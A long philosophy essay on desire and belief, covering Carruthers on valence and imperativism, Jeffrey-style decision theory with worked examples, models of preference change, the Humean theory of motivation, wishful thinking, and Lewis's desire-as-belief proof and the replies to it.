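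This argument is less decisive than it looks. Ruth Millikan has long held that some simple representations both describe and direct. She calls them "pushmi-pullyu" representations, after the Doctor Dolittle animal with a head at each end. A honeybee's dance, for example, both indicates where the nectar is and sends other bees there. Thirst could work this way too, by representing drinking as good for the animal and directing it to drink. Carruthers accepts that an imperativist could say this, but he thinks she would have to show that the command plays some role. An imperativist can answer that evolution kept the signal both for the information it carries and for what it makes animals do, so the same theories of representation that make it a description should also make it a command.

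Carruthers also uses brain anatomy to argue against imperativism, the view that valence is an instruction to act. The networks for pleasure and displeasure link deeper structures with the orbitofrontal cortex, just behind the eyes, whereas decisions to act depend on other areas. If valence were an instruction, he argues, we should expect to find it near the areas that plan movements or keep goals in mind. This counts against imperativism only if commands have to be located near the systems that carry them out, but a command can come from a distant part of the brain.

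His argument from attention is better. People find it hard to look away from a gruesome accident. If the unpleasantness of seeing it were a command to have less of that experience, they should turn away at once. If the unpleasantness instead represents the accident as bad, their looking makes sense, because bad things are important to know about. An imperativist could say that curiosity overrides the command, but she has to explain why the worst sights so often hold our attention.

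Barlassina and Hayward argue that unpleasantness can't consist in representing something as bad, because a trainee doctor and an experienced one can both see that a wound is bad while only the trainee finds it unpleasant to look at. Carruthers replies that the experienced doctor only judges that the wound is bad, whereas the trainee also has a more primitive, wordless representation of badness. This reply seems fair, but it implies that the representation that unsettles the trainee is not a belief in the ordinary sense, since the experienced doctor has the belief and stays calm.

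### Felt desires and goals

Carruthers works out what his theory implies for desire in his book *Explaining our Actions* (2025). In *Pleasure and Desire*, a blog post about the book, he says that philosophers confuse felt desires with goals. When you imagine a swim, your brain responds with some degree of pleasure, which becomes part of how you represent the swim. This is a felt desire. It is correct if swimming would be good for you in the relevant sense and incorrect if not, so it has the direction of fit that philosophers usually reserve for beliefs. It then contributes to your decision, and if you decide to go, you form an intention. He thinks only the intention is a state that the world has to fit.

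Carruthers makes one exception, for the urge to move that also comes with felt desires. The same process of evaluation sets off this urge separately, and it will lead to action unless something holds it back. For example, a frightened man feels his legs start to run before he has decided anything. Carruthers uses these urges to explain wanting without liking, because an urge can make an animal act even when it neither feels nor expects pleasure.

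On this account, thirst is partly an urge and partly a representation that can be wrong. In the sham-drinking experiments, the animals became less thirsty although their bodies had gained no water. If thirst represents how good it would be to drink, theirs now represented drinking as less good than it would have been. Hume's claim that a passion can't misrepresent anything would then be false even of thirst, his own example.

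Imperativism preserves more of Hume's view. A command can be foolish or pointless, but it can't be true or false, so a belief and a drive remain different in kind. Hume would be wrong only in thinking that thirst has no content. But if valence lies behind every decision, and valence is a command to have more or less of some experience, then, oddly, all our decisions aim at our own experiences. A mother who fetches her child a drink would really be after a better feeling for herself. Carruthers counts this among the issues at stake in the debate, and it will be unwelcome to Humeans who think that people can want things for others.

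If Carruthers is right, we should stop contrasting states that represent with states that move us, because the main ingredient of a felt desire is a representation. But he doesn't think that a representation of value moves anyone directly. It has to influence a decision or strengthen an existing urge. The patients who would not squeeze harder for more money may show what happens when it fails to do so. They seem to have registered the money's value without gripping any harder. The evidence is indirect, since a skin response measures arousal and not valence. An imperativist could also say that the patients' brains produced a command to squeeze harder, but that it didn't reach the hand.

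Millikan's two-sided states suggest that the contrast between beliefs and desires may not apply to the simplest minds. A bee that follows a dance needs only one state, which both represents where the nectar is and makes the bee fly there. These two functions are separate in animals that can store a fact before they have any use for it, as the mice did in the maze. Two-sided states look rather like besires, but they don't show that moral judgements are besires, because a person who judges that lying is wrong can reason from that judgement in ways that a bee can't reason from a dance.

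## Are preferences downstream of beliefs?

A mouse can learn where food is before it wants any, and a walker can notice a stream hours before she is thirsty. Once she wants a drink, her belief about where the stream is helps determine which way she prefers to go. Decision theory gives an exact account of how this works. It is less clear whether every change of preference happens this way, and whether a belief can give someone a basic preference she did not already have.

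### Working out a preference

In *The Logic of Decision* (1965), the philosopher Richard Jeffrey used the following formula for the value, or "desirability", of an option A:

V(A) = Σ P(w|A)·V(w)

Each *w* is one way things could turn out, P(w|A) is how likely the agent thinks *w* is if A is true, and V(w) is how much she values *w*. To find the value of A, we multiply each V(w) by P(w|A) and add up the results.

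Suppose the thirsty walker values drinking from the stream at 10 if the water is clean and −20 if it is foul, and staying thirsty at −2. Her preference then depends on how likely she thinks it is that the water is clean.

| Chance that the water is clean | Value of drinking | Value of staying thirsty | Preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−20) = 7 | −2 | Drink |
| 60% | 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−20) = −2 | −2 | Neither |
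| 50% | 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−20) = −5 | −2 | Stay thirsty |

Her confidence that the stream is clean might fall from 90% to 50% because she sees a dead sheep on the bank. This would happen if, in these hills, there were a carcass beside 90% of foul streams and 10% of clean ones. Of every 100 streams, nine of the 90 clean ones and nine of the ten foul ones would have a carcass, so half the streams with a carcass would be clean. Her preference reverses, although she values clean water, foul water and thirst as she did before.

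In Leonard Savage's 1954 decision theory, an agent has basic values only for the final consequences of her actions, and we calculate the value of the actions from these. Jeffrey instead applied the same function V to every proposition, so the walker can prefer that the stream be clean even if she has no decision to make about it. But Jeffrey's theory doesn't mark any preference as basic. The value of 10 for drinking clean water is an average over further possibilities, such as that the water is icy or that a farmer will shout at her.

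Richard Bradley, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, doubts that we ever reach a preference that depends on no beliefs. We want to be rich and healthy, but not if this would make other people envious enough to kill us, and even a preference for chocolate over strawberry ice cream depends on what we believe about the two. We can still have basic preferences, though, because we can prefer something for its own sake and yet lose that preference when we learn something new.

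One can also argue that some preferences must be basic. If someone has each of her preferences only because of another, the chain either goes on forever or circles back on itself. A finite brain cannot store an endless chain. Preferences can strengthen each other in a circle, since a man may enjoy cooking more because he gardens and enjoy gardening more because he cooks. But if neither appealed to him on its own, it is hard to see how either could make the other attractive.

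### Becker's thesis

Perhaps all changes of preference are like the walker's, with new information acting on fixed basic preferences. The economists George Stigler and Gary Becker defended a similar view in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum* ("there is no disputing about tastes") in 1977. They argued that economists can explain behaviour without supposing that people's basic tastes change, or even differ much between people.

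Stigler and Becker suggest that stable basic preferences can explain even heroin addiction and fashion, where preferences seem to change. On their account, a heroin user wants euphoria throughout, but using heroin makes euphoria harder to produce later. If he is unwilling to give up much euphoria, he will take more heroin over time. Similarly, someone who wore shoulder pads in the 1980s but refused to wear them ten years later may have wanted social distinction all along, while the clothes that provided it changed.

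*Becker's thesis and three models of preference change* (Bradley 2009) examines how far this approach can go. Bradley begins with classical conditioning, in the probabilistic rather than the Pavlovian sense. In this model, an agent's preferences change only because she gets new information, as when the walker sees the sheep. In the next model, Jeffrey conditioning, her prior beliefs can change as well, but her basic desires stay fixed. Suppose it is getting dark and the walker sees a pale shape that she thinks is as likely to be a boulder as a sheep. She hasn't learned for certain that there is a carcass, but she is less confident than before that the water is clean. The chance of clean water is 50% if there is a carcass and about 99% if there isn't, so overall it is about 74%. Drinking is then worth about 2.3, and she still prefers it to staying thirsty.

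Bradley's final model, generalised conditioning, also allows the agent's basic desires to change. We need this model if some changes of preference do not come from changes of belief.

Becoming thirsty seems to be such a case. At breakfast, the walker has just had two cups of tea. Clean water is worth only 1 to her, foul water is still worth −20, and going without is worth 0. She is 90% sure that the stream is clean, so drinking from it is worth 0.9 − 2 = −1.1, and she would rather not. By noon she is thirsty and drinking is worth 7, though her beliefs about the stream haven't changed.

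A defender of Becker might say that the walker has always preferred drinking when thirsty to staying thirsty, and has never cared much for water when she isn't thirsty. On this view, the only change by noon was that she had found out she was thirsty.

This description fits her behaviour but explains it wrongly. Thirst can make a child want water before she has any belief about being thirsty, and an absorbed adult may pick up her glass without noticing that her mouth is dry. In both cases, the bodily change alters the preference whether or not anyone learns about it. The defender could instead say that the walker has a fixed ranking of options that include the state of her body, such as drinking while short of water. But then the rats that suddenly wanted salt would have preferred, all their lives, to drink very salty water when deficient, though they had never been deficient before. They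 did have an innate disposition to respond this way. But if we count such dispositions as preferences, Becker's thesis becomes much easier to defend and explains much less about why preferences change.

Bradley also objects that the hidden beliefs needed to keep people's tastes fixed may be as ad hoc as the changes in taste they are supposed to replace. With heroin, there is also direct evidence for a change of taste, because the drug alters how the brain works. If preferences are brain states, it would be surprising if heroin changed only the user's beliefs and the price of euphoria.

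Dietrich and List (2009), in *A Model of Non-Informational Preference Change*, try to represent preference changes that come from experience or psychological shifts instead of information. They describe each option by its properties, only some of which matter to the agent at a given time. Suppose a boy is choosing between a jam tart, which is sweet, and a glass of water, which quenches thirst. If only sweetness matters to him, he will choose the tart. After a football match, quenching his thirst matters too, and he may prefer the water even though he has learned nothing new about either.

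In this model, the boy's preference depends on which properties matter to him and on how he ranks combinations of properties. Only the set of properties that matter changes. The ranking stays fixed, so the model still relies on fixed preferences, at a deeper level. It cannot represent someone who cares about both sweetness and bitterness all his life but gives more weight to sweetness at eight and to bitterness at forty. That seems to be a common way for tastes to change.

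When a basic preference changes, others may have to change with it. Suppose a woman prefers tea to water and water to coffee, and then comes to prefer coffee to tea. She can't keep both of her other preferences, because the three would form a cycle. She could rank the drinks coffee, tea, water or water, coffee, tea. Either ranking gives up only one of the two earlier preferences, so a rule that she should change as little as possible doesn't decide between them. Sven Ove Hansson's model of preference revision deals with this by letting some options be more open to change than others. If she has just discovered a good café, she will move coffee in her ranking and keep tea above water.

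In *Preference change and conservatism*, Grüne-Yanoff (2011) compares Hansson's and Bradley's models of preference change and argues that Bradley's is unrealistic and neglects an important way in which preferences change. Both models describe how a person can keep her preferences consistent after one of them has changed, but neither explains what caused that first change.

In an earlier paper, *The kinematics of belief and desire*, Bradley (2007) treats a change of preference as a matter of judgement and of making up one's mind, not as something that intrinsic desires and information produce mechanically. This is plausible for large decisions. Someone choosing between two jobs often has no fixed numbers to put into a formula, and works out how much she values free evenings while deciding. Bradley's account is much less plausible for thirst, because a thirsty person doesn't make up her mind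 to want water.

### Can reasoning create a basic preference?

News can change what someone wants for its own sake. Suppose a man who has always loved sailing hears that his brother has drowned at sea. He already knew that sailors sometimes drown, and he doesn't think sailing is any more dangerous than before, but he never wants to set foot on a boat again. The new belief caused him to lose a basic preference, but he didn't reason his way out of it.

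Humeans can therefore accept that beliefs cause basic preferences, but they deny that reasoning can take someone from beliefs alone to a new desire. *The Humean Theory of Motivation Reformulated and Defended* (Sinhababu 2009) adds this denial as a second thesis to the familiar one that action requires only a desire and a belief about means. The second thesis, called "Desire Out? Desire In!", is that reasoning can change a desire only if one of its premises is a desire. Smith's version of the Humean theory has no such thesis. Sinhababu argues that without it, reasoning could give a person a new desire with no help from the desires she already had, and reason would then look more like the master of the passions than their slave.

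The second thesis also bears on whether moral judgements can be beliefs and necessarily motivate the people who make them. Smith can accept a qualified version of both claims, because he thinks that a rational person who judges that she ought to do something will come to desire it. Sinhababu can't accept both, since that desire would come from a belief by reasoning alone. His theses are about human beings, and he allows that other creatures might work differently.

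Stephen Darwall presented a possible counterexample in *Impartial Reason* (1983). Roberta, a student who has grown up in comfort, sees a film about textile workers in the American South. Their work is damaging their lungs and their employers punish them for trying to organise. She is shocked and dismayed, and decides to give up several hours a week to support a boycott. Darwall thinks we need not suppose that an earlier desire explains her decision.

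Thomas Nagel's *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970) suggests one account of what happened. Nagel distinguished desires that simply come over us, such as hunger, from "motivated" desires, which we have for reasons. If a hungry man finds nothing in his fridge, his desire to go shopping is motivated. His reason includes another desire, his hunger, but Nagel thinks that some motivated desires don't depend on another desire. A person who sees that she will need something in the future, or that someone else needs it now, can be moved by that fact. Once it has moved her, we can truly say that she wants to act on it, but it doesn't follow that the desire came first and made the fact matter to her. On this account, Roberta wants to help the workers because she sees that she has a reason to help them.

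In papers from the late 1970s, John McDowell argues instead that the way a virtuous person sees a situation can be enough to explain what she does. A kind person who notices that someone is in distress sees the distress as calling for help, and she doesn't need a separate desire to help people. Someone who can recite the same facts but feels no inclination to act, McDowell says, doesn't see the situation in the same way. On this view, if Roberta is kind, her understanding of the workers' lives is enough to explain why she joins the boycott.

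Sinhababu thinks Roberta already had a desire that the film activated, such as an aversion to people suffering. He infers this from more than her action, because he thinks desires also affect what we feel and notice. A vivid picture of what we want gives us pleasure, and a vivid picture of the opposite gives us displeasure. We pay more attention to things we associate with what we want, so a hungry person who walks into a kitchen notices the coconut cream pie and not the grain of the table. Vivid images also strengthen desires. If Roberta already had an aversion to suffering, we would expect the film to dismay her, the coughing workers to hold her attention more than the looms, and the film to move her more than a page of statistics would.

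Hume gave a historical example of the last effect. Themistocles had a plan to burn the ships of the other Greeks and make Athens supreme at sea. He told only Aristides, who reported to the Athenians that the plan was very advantageous but very unjust, and they rejected it unanimously. Hume didn't think this showed an exceptional love of justice, because the Athenians had heard only the abstract word "advantage". If they had been able to picture the burning ships, they might have voted the other way.

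Nagel and McDowell can answer some of this. They could say that being dismayed is part of seeing that someone else's suffering matters. They could also say that a film moves Roberta more than statistics do because it teaches her things they leave out, such as what it is like to struggle for breath.

But vivid images also affect people who don't learn anything from them. Someone who has eaten her mother's soup a hundred times knows how it tastes, but she still wants it more when she smells it cooking. The film might make a former mill worker angrier than she had been for years, even if she learned nothing new from it. Sinhababu's account explains both reactions, because it holds that a vivid image can strengthen a desire without providing any information.

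The three accounts also differ about a second student, who watches the same film, answers every question about it correctly and feels no wish to help. Sinhababu will say that she lacks Roberta's aversion. Nagel can say that she fails to respond to a reason she has, which may be a fair criticism of her but doesn't explain why Roberta responded and she didn't. McDowell has to say that she doesn't really see what Roberta sees. Like Cholbi's reply about the brain-damaged patients, this saves the theory by treating her lack of motivation as evidence that she lacks the relevant understanding. We need some further sign that her understanding differs from Roberta's, and she answered all our questions correctly.

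Of the three accounts, Sinhababu's seems to fit Roberta best. It is also more than a stipulation, because there could be evidence against it. If she had felt nothing during the film, thought about the workers no more than about the looms, and then rearranged her life to help them, any prior desire would have been hard to detect. The professor with basal ganglia damage, who said he did things only because he ought to, may have been like this. He may have been wrong about why he acted, but he is a better example for Nagel than Roberta is.

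Even if reasoning can't produce a basic desire, it may still be able to show that something is wrong with one. Smith now thinks that what it is to be an agent best explains how we can criticise such desires. This would let us say that the unmoved student ought to care about the workers, but not that thinking harder would make her care.

### Can we be wrong about what we value?

People often speak as though they had discovered their preferences. A man might say he thought he wanted to be a lawyer but had really been following his father's plan. The economist Charles Plott argued in 1996 that people may not know their own tastes until they have some experience of consuming things. *Preference Discovery* models this process and departs from the usual assumption in economics that people have stable preferences and know what they are. A person who has not yet discovered her tastes may choose badly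 even if she knows everything about the products on sale.

John Wentworth and David Lorell, who work on the theory of agents, propose that we hold beliefs about our own values and revise them much as we revise other beliefs. But facts about the world do not seem to tell us what to value, so it is unclear what the evidence for these beliefs could be. They suggest it is reward, by which they mean the brain's signal that something is good or bad.

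Their example is a person who tries escamoles, a Mexican dish, and likes the taste. This is a reward, so she concludes that she values escamoles. Then someone tells her that they are ant larvae. She pictures the larvae wriggling, feels disgusted, and lowers her estimate of how much she values the dish. Someone else tells her that escamoles are very healthy. She already believes that she values health, so she raises her estimate without feeling any reward. Finally, she realizes that any insect in her mouth would disgust her. Her disgust may come from this built-in aversion and not from anything she values, so she undoes part of the reduction.

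In the last step, she reasons as statisticians do when they "explain away" a piece of evidence. Suppose a lawn is wet if it rained or the sprinkler was on, and each happens on half of all nights, independently. Of the four equally likely combinations, three leave the lawn wet and two of those include rain, so a wet lawn makes the probability of rain two thirds. If we then learn that the sprinkler was on, the probability falls back to a half, because the sprinkler already accounts for the wet grass. In the same way, the aversion to insects already accounts for the disgust.

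The proposal goes further than incentive learning, in which a rat that tastes sugar again after an illness may simply come to want it less. Wentworth and Lorell think people also have beliefs about their own values, which they can correct by argument as well as by tasting.

Steven Byrnes, who writes about neuroscience and artificial intelligence, agrees that desires change as we learn and think, but objects to describing this as learning about our values. When someone learns about the moon, her beliefs should move closer to the facts about it, but Byrnes doesn't think our desires are approaching any fixed set of values. In *Valence & Normativity*, he argues that desires, preferences and values all come from what he calls valence, a signal in the brain that makes a thought attractive or unattractive. If he is right, a person's desire to sit down and her desire for justice both come from this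 signal, which changes with what she experiences and thinks about and need not settle on any particular values.

Wentworth and Lorell reply that they are describing how people reason, and that people can reason about their values as though there were a fact to discover even if there is none. In a follow-up, *Values Are Real Like Harry Potter*, they compare values to an unfamiliar object in a computer-generated video. No such object exists outside the video, but a viewer can still notice a scratch on it and predict that the scratch will be there when the object reappears. Someone's values could be like this if there are stable patterns in what she finds rewarding.

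This partly answers Byrnes's objection, but it makes it harder to say when someone is wrong. If the left half of the television screen turns blue, a viewer will conclude that the television is faulty, but she could also say that the object in the video has turned half blue, since there is no real object to check. The same problem arises for values. When a depressed man no longer enjoys singing, we can say that his illness is hiding how much he values it, or that he values singing only when he is well. When a man enjoys a drug that he wishes he had never tried, we can say that the pleasure is a false sign of what he values, or that it is part of what he values. In each case, both descriptions may fit all the facts about reward.

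A defender can say that some uncertainty of this kind is normal. In a statistical model of a gas, for example, the speeds of all the particles determine the temperature only approximately, and temperature is still a useful quantity. But the uncertainty about the temperature is tiny, while two people can disagree completely about whether the drug user values the drug.

Many changes of value don't look like discoveries either. A grandmother who once loved parties and now prefers quiet evenings usually thinks she has changed, not that she was wrong about herself at twenty. Wentworth and Lorell can accept this, since an object in a video can also change over time. Their proposal is more convincing for cases where someone has a reason to distrust a particular feeling, such as the disgust at the larvae, than as a general account of how people come to want new things.

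Believing that one values something is not the same as valuing it. The would-be lawyer believed for years that he wanted to practise law, and the belief took him through law school. A Humean would say that something else must have moved him, such as a desire to do what he valued or to please his father. If the belief moved him by itself, it functioned as a desire, which is close to the view that a desire is a belief about what is good. David Lewis tried to refute that view with a formal proof.

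### Can desires shape beliefs?

Preferences also influence beliefs, and some of this influence is reasonable. Suppose the thirsty walker has seen the sheep and thinks the stream is as likely to be foul as clean. Her best option is to stay thirsty, which is worth −2. If she could test the water first, she would drink if it was clean, worth 10, and go without if it was foul, worth −2. These outcomes are equally likely, so their expected value is 4, and the test is worth 6 more to her than staying thirsty without it. At breakfast, when clean water was worth only 1 and going without was worth 0, the same test would have been worth 0.5. Her thirst gives her twelve times as much reason to find out about the stream, but it should not affect the test's result.

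Wishful thinking is different, because the desire affects the conclusion. In an experiment reported in *Wishful Seeing* (2010), Emily Balcetis and David Dunning made some students thirsty by giving them salty pretzels and let others drink as much water as they wanted. Then they asked each student to estimate how far away a bottle of water was. The thirsty students judged it to be closer.

Critics of experiments like this one, including Chaz Firestone and Brian Scholl, point out that people may report something different without seeing anything different. This matters for whether desire changes perception, but not for whether it changes belief, because a sincere mistake about the distance is a false belief whatever its cause. It is a bigger problem if the students guessed what the researchers were looking for and answered accordingly, as someone who has just eaten a lot of pretzels and is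 looking at a bottle of water might well do. So the experiment alone gives some evidence of wishful thinking, but not strong evidence.

Sinhababu's account suggests how wishful thinking could happen without anyone deciding to deceive herself. If a desire draws our attention to things we associate with what we want, the thirsty walker will notice how clear the stream is and spend less time looking at the sheep. She could weigh everything she notices correctly and still end up too confident, because what she notices is a biased sample. Thinking that the water is clean also makes her feel better, which gives her a reason to stop looking.

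A small bias can be enough to change what she does. She should drink only if the chance of clean water is above 60%, and the evidence supports 50%. If her thirst raises her estimate to 65%, she drinks, because drinking appears to be worth −0.5, which is better than staying thirsty. At 50%, drinking is worth −5, which is worse than staying thirsty.

Under what the economist Ken Binmore calls the Aesop principle, an agent's preferences, her beliefs and her view of what is possible should be independent of each other. The name comes from the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides that they must be sour. The fox lets what is possible affect what he believes, and the walker lets what she wants affect what she believes. In both cases, we could still correctly calculate a preference from the resulting belief using Jeffrey's formula, but the preference would rest on a belief that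 the agent holds partly because of what she wanted.

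## Could a desire be a belief that something is good?

So far, what someone prefers has depended partly on her beliefs and partly on something else, such as thirst, that makes one outcome worth more to her than another. According to the desire-as-belief thesis, a belief can also make an outcome worth more to her, because a rational agent desires something exactly as much as she believes it to be good. The philosopher David Lewis formulated this thesis in 1988 to refute it.

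Lewis took the thesis as a challenge to the Humean theory of motivation. Suppose a man believes it would be good to help an old woman across the road. Lewis's imagined opponent holds that nobody can believe this without wanting to help. If so, coming to believe it is enough to make the man want to help, whatever he wanted before.

### Lewis's proof

Let *p* be the proposition that a woman's brother will move to Lisbon, and let *p*° (pronounced "p halo") be the proposition that it would be good if he did. P(p°) is how confident she is that the move would be good. U(p) is how much she desires it, on a scale from 0 to 1, and corresponds to V in Jeffrey's formula. The thesis is then

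U(p) = P(p°)

If she is 70% sure that the move would be good, she desires it to degree 0.7.

Lewis adds a premise, called invariance, that learning *p* is true doesn't change how much an agent desires *p*. In Jeffrey's formula, the value of *p* is an average over the ways *p* could come true, weighted by how likely each would be if *p* were true. Learning *p* doesn't change those weights, so if the agent also values each outcome as before, the average should stay the same. The premise can therefore hold even though people usually stop longing for things once they have them.

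Bradley and List (2009), in *Desire-as-belief revisited*, set out what follows. Write P_p and U_p for her probabilities and desires after she learns *p*. Then

P(p°|p) = P_p(p°) = U_p(p) = U(p) = P(p°)

The first step is Bayesian updating, the usual rule for learning, and the third is invariance. The second step applies the thesis after she learns *p*, and the fourth applies it before. So learning that her brother will move must leave her exactly as confident as before that the move would be good. This must remain true whatever else she learns.

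Suppose she starts by thinking that all four combinations of truth values for *p* and *p*° are equally likely. A reliable friend might then tell her that *p* and *p*° are not both true, or instead that at least one of them is true.

| | At first | Told "not both" | Told "at least one" |
|---|---|---|---|
| He moves, and it would be good | 1/4 | 0 | 1/3 |
| He moves, and it would not be good | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
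| He stays, and moving would be good | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| He stays, and moving would not be good | 1/4 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Probability that moving would be good | 1/2 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| The same probability, given that he moves | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |

At first the last two rows agree. After she hears "not both", the thesis sets her desire for the move at 1/3. If she then learns that he is moving, the thesis sets it at 0, although by invariance her desire should not have changed. So except in trivial cases, she can't satisfy both the thesis and invariance while updating her beliefs in the usual way. Lewis concluded that the thesis is false.

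Hájek and Pettit observe in *Desire Beyond Belief* (2004) that the mismatch between desire and belief can be large and can go in either direction, so a defender can't save the view by claiming only that the two roughly match.

### Desire as expected goodness

Broome (1991), in *Desire, belief and expectation*, argues that a rational person desires something to the extent that she expects good from it:

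U(p) = Σ i·P(G_i|p)

Here G_i is the proposition that the world is good to degree *i*. If the woman thinks the move has a 60% chance of leading to an outcome of goodness 10 and a 40% chance of leading to one of goodness 5, she desires the move to degree 8. Lewis's table is not a problem for this equation, because the equation's probabilities are already conditional on *p*.

Broome thinks that Humeans and their opponents can both accept his equation and disagree only about whether people's desires determine how good a world is. But he gives up the idea that the strength of a desire is someone's confidence in a single claim, such as "the move would be good". Williams (2010), in *Counterfactual desire as belief*, points out that it is natural to want more, such as an explanation of how believing that it is good to give this money to charity could move someone to give it.

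Lewis discussed a simpler version of Broome's view, in which the desire for *p* equals the probability, given *p*, that something objectively good happens. He called it "not the right form of anti-Humeanism". Campbell explains why in *Against Lewis on 'Desire as Belief'* (2017). If everyone's desires depend on the same objective good, two rational people who start from the same assumptions and have the same evidence must want the same things. Someone can think that a person's beliefs fix her desires without accepting this. In *A triviality result for the "Desire by Necessity" thesis* (2015), Nissan-Rozen argues that Broome's thesis and three other reasonable conditions can all hold only in trivial cases.

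Campbell himself replies that Lewis misunderstood *p*°. He argues that, if the thesis is true, the woman's confidence in *p*° must equal her confidence that something good happens given *p*. Learning *p* would then never change her confidence in *p*°, and Lewis would be wrong to treat *p* and *p*° as separate propositions whose combinations can have any probabilities. However, Lewis had argued earlier that no proposition's probability can match a conditional probability through every change of belief. If he was right, Campbell has found another reason to reject the thesis. Campbell acknowledges this possibility but notes that Lewis's earlier results are controversial.

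### Does causal decision theory help?

Jeffrey's formula measures how good the news that *p* would be. Suppose a gene causes both a love of chess and heart disease. If a woman took up chess, that would be bad news about her heart, even though playing chess would do it no harm. Causal decision theorists therefore weight each outcome by how likely *p* would be to bring it about, rather than by how strongly *p* indicates it.

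Byrne and Hájek (1997), in *David Hume, David Lewis, and decision theory*, argue that a defender of the thesis can avoid the argument against it by measuring desire causally, because invariance then fails. Before the woman finds out that she will take up chess, she thinks her heart is probably healthy, so she expects chess to bring her many happy years. Afterwards she expects fewer, though chess would not be the cause. But desire then no longer measures what she would be glad to hear. Lewis thought that it should, and that causal decision theory should tell us only what to choose.

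Williams replies that Lewis's argument can be rebuilt. If an agent knows exactly what each act would cause, her causal weights on one standard formulation of causal decision theory are the same as Jeffrey's, so the original contradiction returns. Williams derives a similar contradiction for a formulation based on objective chances.

One formulation does escape, using a method called imaging, which weights outcomes by what would happen in the nearest possible world where *p* is true. Williams thinks imaging is a terrible guide to action. On some theories, it is true that if we flipped a fair coin a billion times, it wouldn't land heads every time. Suppose the devil offers someone one Smartie for not playing, or two if she flips the coin a billion times and gets at least one tail, but sends her to hell if she gets only heads. Imaging gives the risk of hell no weight, so by its standard she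 should play, even if she knows that the risk is real. This example depends on a disputed theory of such conditionals, but it is hard to see why an agent should ever give no weight to a disaster that she knows could happen.

Byrne and Hájek also suggest that Lewis may have refuted the thesis only for "hyper-idealised" agents, or that decision theory may be unable to express what anti-Humeans believe. Both suggestions are reasonable, since few people have exact probabilities for what is good. But anyone who uses either to defend the thesis has to give up the equation, at least for ordinary people, and say what should replace it.

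### Could "good" change its meaning?

Lewis keeps *p*° the same while the woman's beliefs change. Hájek and Pettit point out that this may be a mistake if "good" is indexical, like "I" or "here". On one such view, when she says the move would be good, she means she approves of it. As her attitudes change, the sentence expresses a different proposition. The 1/3 and the 0 in the table then concern the proposition it used to express, so they needn't match her present desire.

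Lewis had anticipated this reply and called it "too easy". For a desire of any strength, we can probably find some proposition that the agent believes to the same degree, but we learn nothing about goodness from this. Hájek and Pettit answer that some ethical theories give an independent reason for the meaning to shift. For example, many consequentialists say that the right act for a person is the one with the best expected results given her own probabilities, so what is right for her depends on what she believes.

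The indexical view makes disagreement hard to explain. If the woman says that the move would be good and her mother says that it wouldn't, each is reporting her own attitude, and both reports can be true. Hájek and Pettit suggest that the two women still have something to discuss if they assume that their minds work alike, because a difference in attitude would then be a sign that one of them has gone wrong. Even so, their statements don't contradict each other.

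It is also unclear how much the reply helps an anti-Humean. If her belief that the move would be good is a belief that she approves of it, a Humean will not be surprised that she also wants it. Many anti-Humeans hoped to show that beliefs about things independent of our attitudes can move us.

### Separating facts from values

The friend's news was unusual because it concerned both what will happen and what would be good. Bradley and List treat each possibility as a pair made up of all the facts and all the truths about what is good. They calculate the pair's probability by multiplying the probabilities of its two parts. So if the woman learns only facts, such as that her brother has booked a flight, her beliefs about goodness don't change, and both the thesis and invariance can hold.

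To keep both, Bradley and List have to exclude any correlation between the facts and what is good. Yet many of our beliefs about what is good depend on facts. For example, a walker who sees a dead sheep beside a stream should become less confident that drinking the water would be good. Bradley and List consider the thesis most defensible when it covers only complete descriptions of the facts, which would already specify whether the water is clean. But we rarely have desires about anything so detailed, and for less complete descriptions, desire and belief in goodness may differ.

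Bradley and List think we should give up invariance where facts and values are correlated. Suppose an athlete is poor at the 100 metres but good at the high jump. She may hope that high jumpers make better athletes than sprinters. If she learns that she will run the 100 metres unexpectedly well, she may hope for the opposite. It isn't strange for such a preference to change when she learns a fact.

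### Is invariance true?

Stefánsson and Bradley, in *Desire, Expectation and Invariance* (2015), go further and argue that invariance conflicts with the decision theory that Lewis was using. Jeffrey's values are usually taken to measure how welcome a piece of news would be. A tautology such as "it will rain or it won't" is no news at all, so it gets a value of 0. Since *p* and not-*p* together cover every possibility,

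0 = P(p)·U(p) + P(not p)·U(not p)

Suppose a patient has a 50% chance of surviving an operation. The news that he will survive is worth 10 to him, and the news that he won't is worth −10. If he becomes 90% sure that he will survive, the values become 2 and −18. If he becomes certain, the news that he will survive is worth nothing, because he already knows. He still prefers life to death by 20 points. Stefánsson and Bradley quote Socrates, who says in Plato's *Symposium* that we desire only what we don't already have.

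Lewis defended invariance by imagining possibilities so detailed that they specify what is good as well as what happens. Suppose pain is the only good and we are all about to be in agony forever. Lewis says he must value this case highly, although he thinks it very unlikely, because in it pain is good. If every possibility settles its own value, his beliefs about what is good don't affect how he values it, and learning that it is actual can't change its value. Stefánsson and Bradley reply that such a possibility would have to include a statement about its own goodness. Someone can believe that rain would be good without accepting that there are propositions about their own goodness.

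One might still object that how good something is shouldn't depend on how likely it is. Stefánsson and Bradley answer that only the zero point of the scale moves and the ranking of outcomes stays the same. This meets the objection, but "good" now means something closer to "better than I currently expect". They recognise that the content of claims about degrees of goodness must change as the agent learns, so they too accept a kind of indexical goodness.

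They also refute the original thesis with a different argument. Suppose two friends, Ann and Bob, fall overboard. You are 90% sure that it would be good to save Ann, so your desire to save her is 0.9. You think saving both is about twice as desirable, which would require a desire of 1.8, but no probability can be greater than 1. If you are instead 95% sure that it would be good to save both, then saving both is less than 6% more desirable than saving Ann alone, so once she was safe you would have little reason to go back for Bob. If six friends were in the water, and saving all of them were six times as desirable as saving one, you couldn't be more than 1/6 sure that it would be good to save any particular friend.

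This objection works against any version of the thesis on which things are simply good or not good, including causal and indexical versions. These versions equate the strength of a desire with confidence that its object is good, and leave no room for degrees of goodness. Broome's thesis avoids the problem, and so does a more general desire-as-belief thesis, U(p) = Σ i·P(p°_i), where p°_i is the proposition that *p* is good to degree *i*. Stefánsson and Bradley argue that both are consistent with Jeffrey's theory if the content of claims about goodness can shift.

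The case of Ann and Bob seems more damaging than Lewis's proof, because it doesn't depend on any assumption about how learning affects desire.

### What does the proof show about motivation?

A Humean could accept Lewis's thesis, because it is about how strongly rational people desire things, while the Humean theory of motivation is about what moves people to act. Smith, for example, allows that rationality may require people with certain beliefs to have certain desires, even though the two are distinct states. So even if the equation were true of every rational agent, her desire might still be distinct from her belief and be what moves her.

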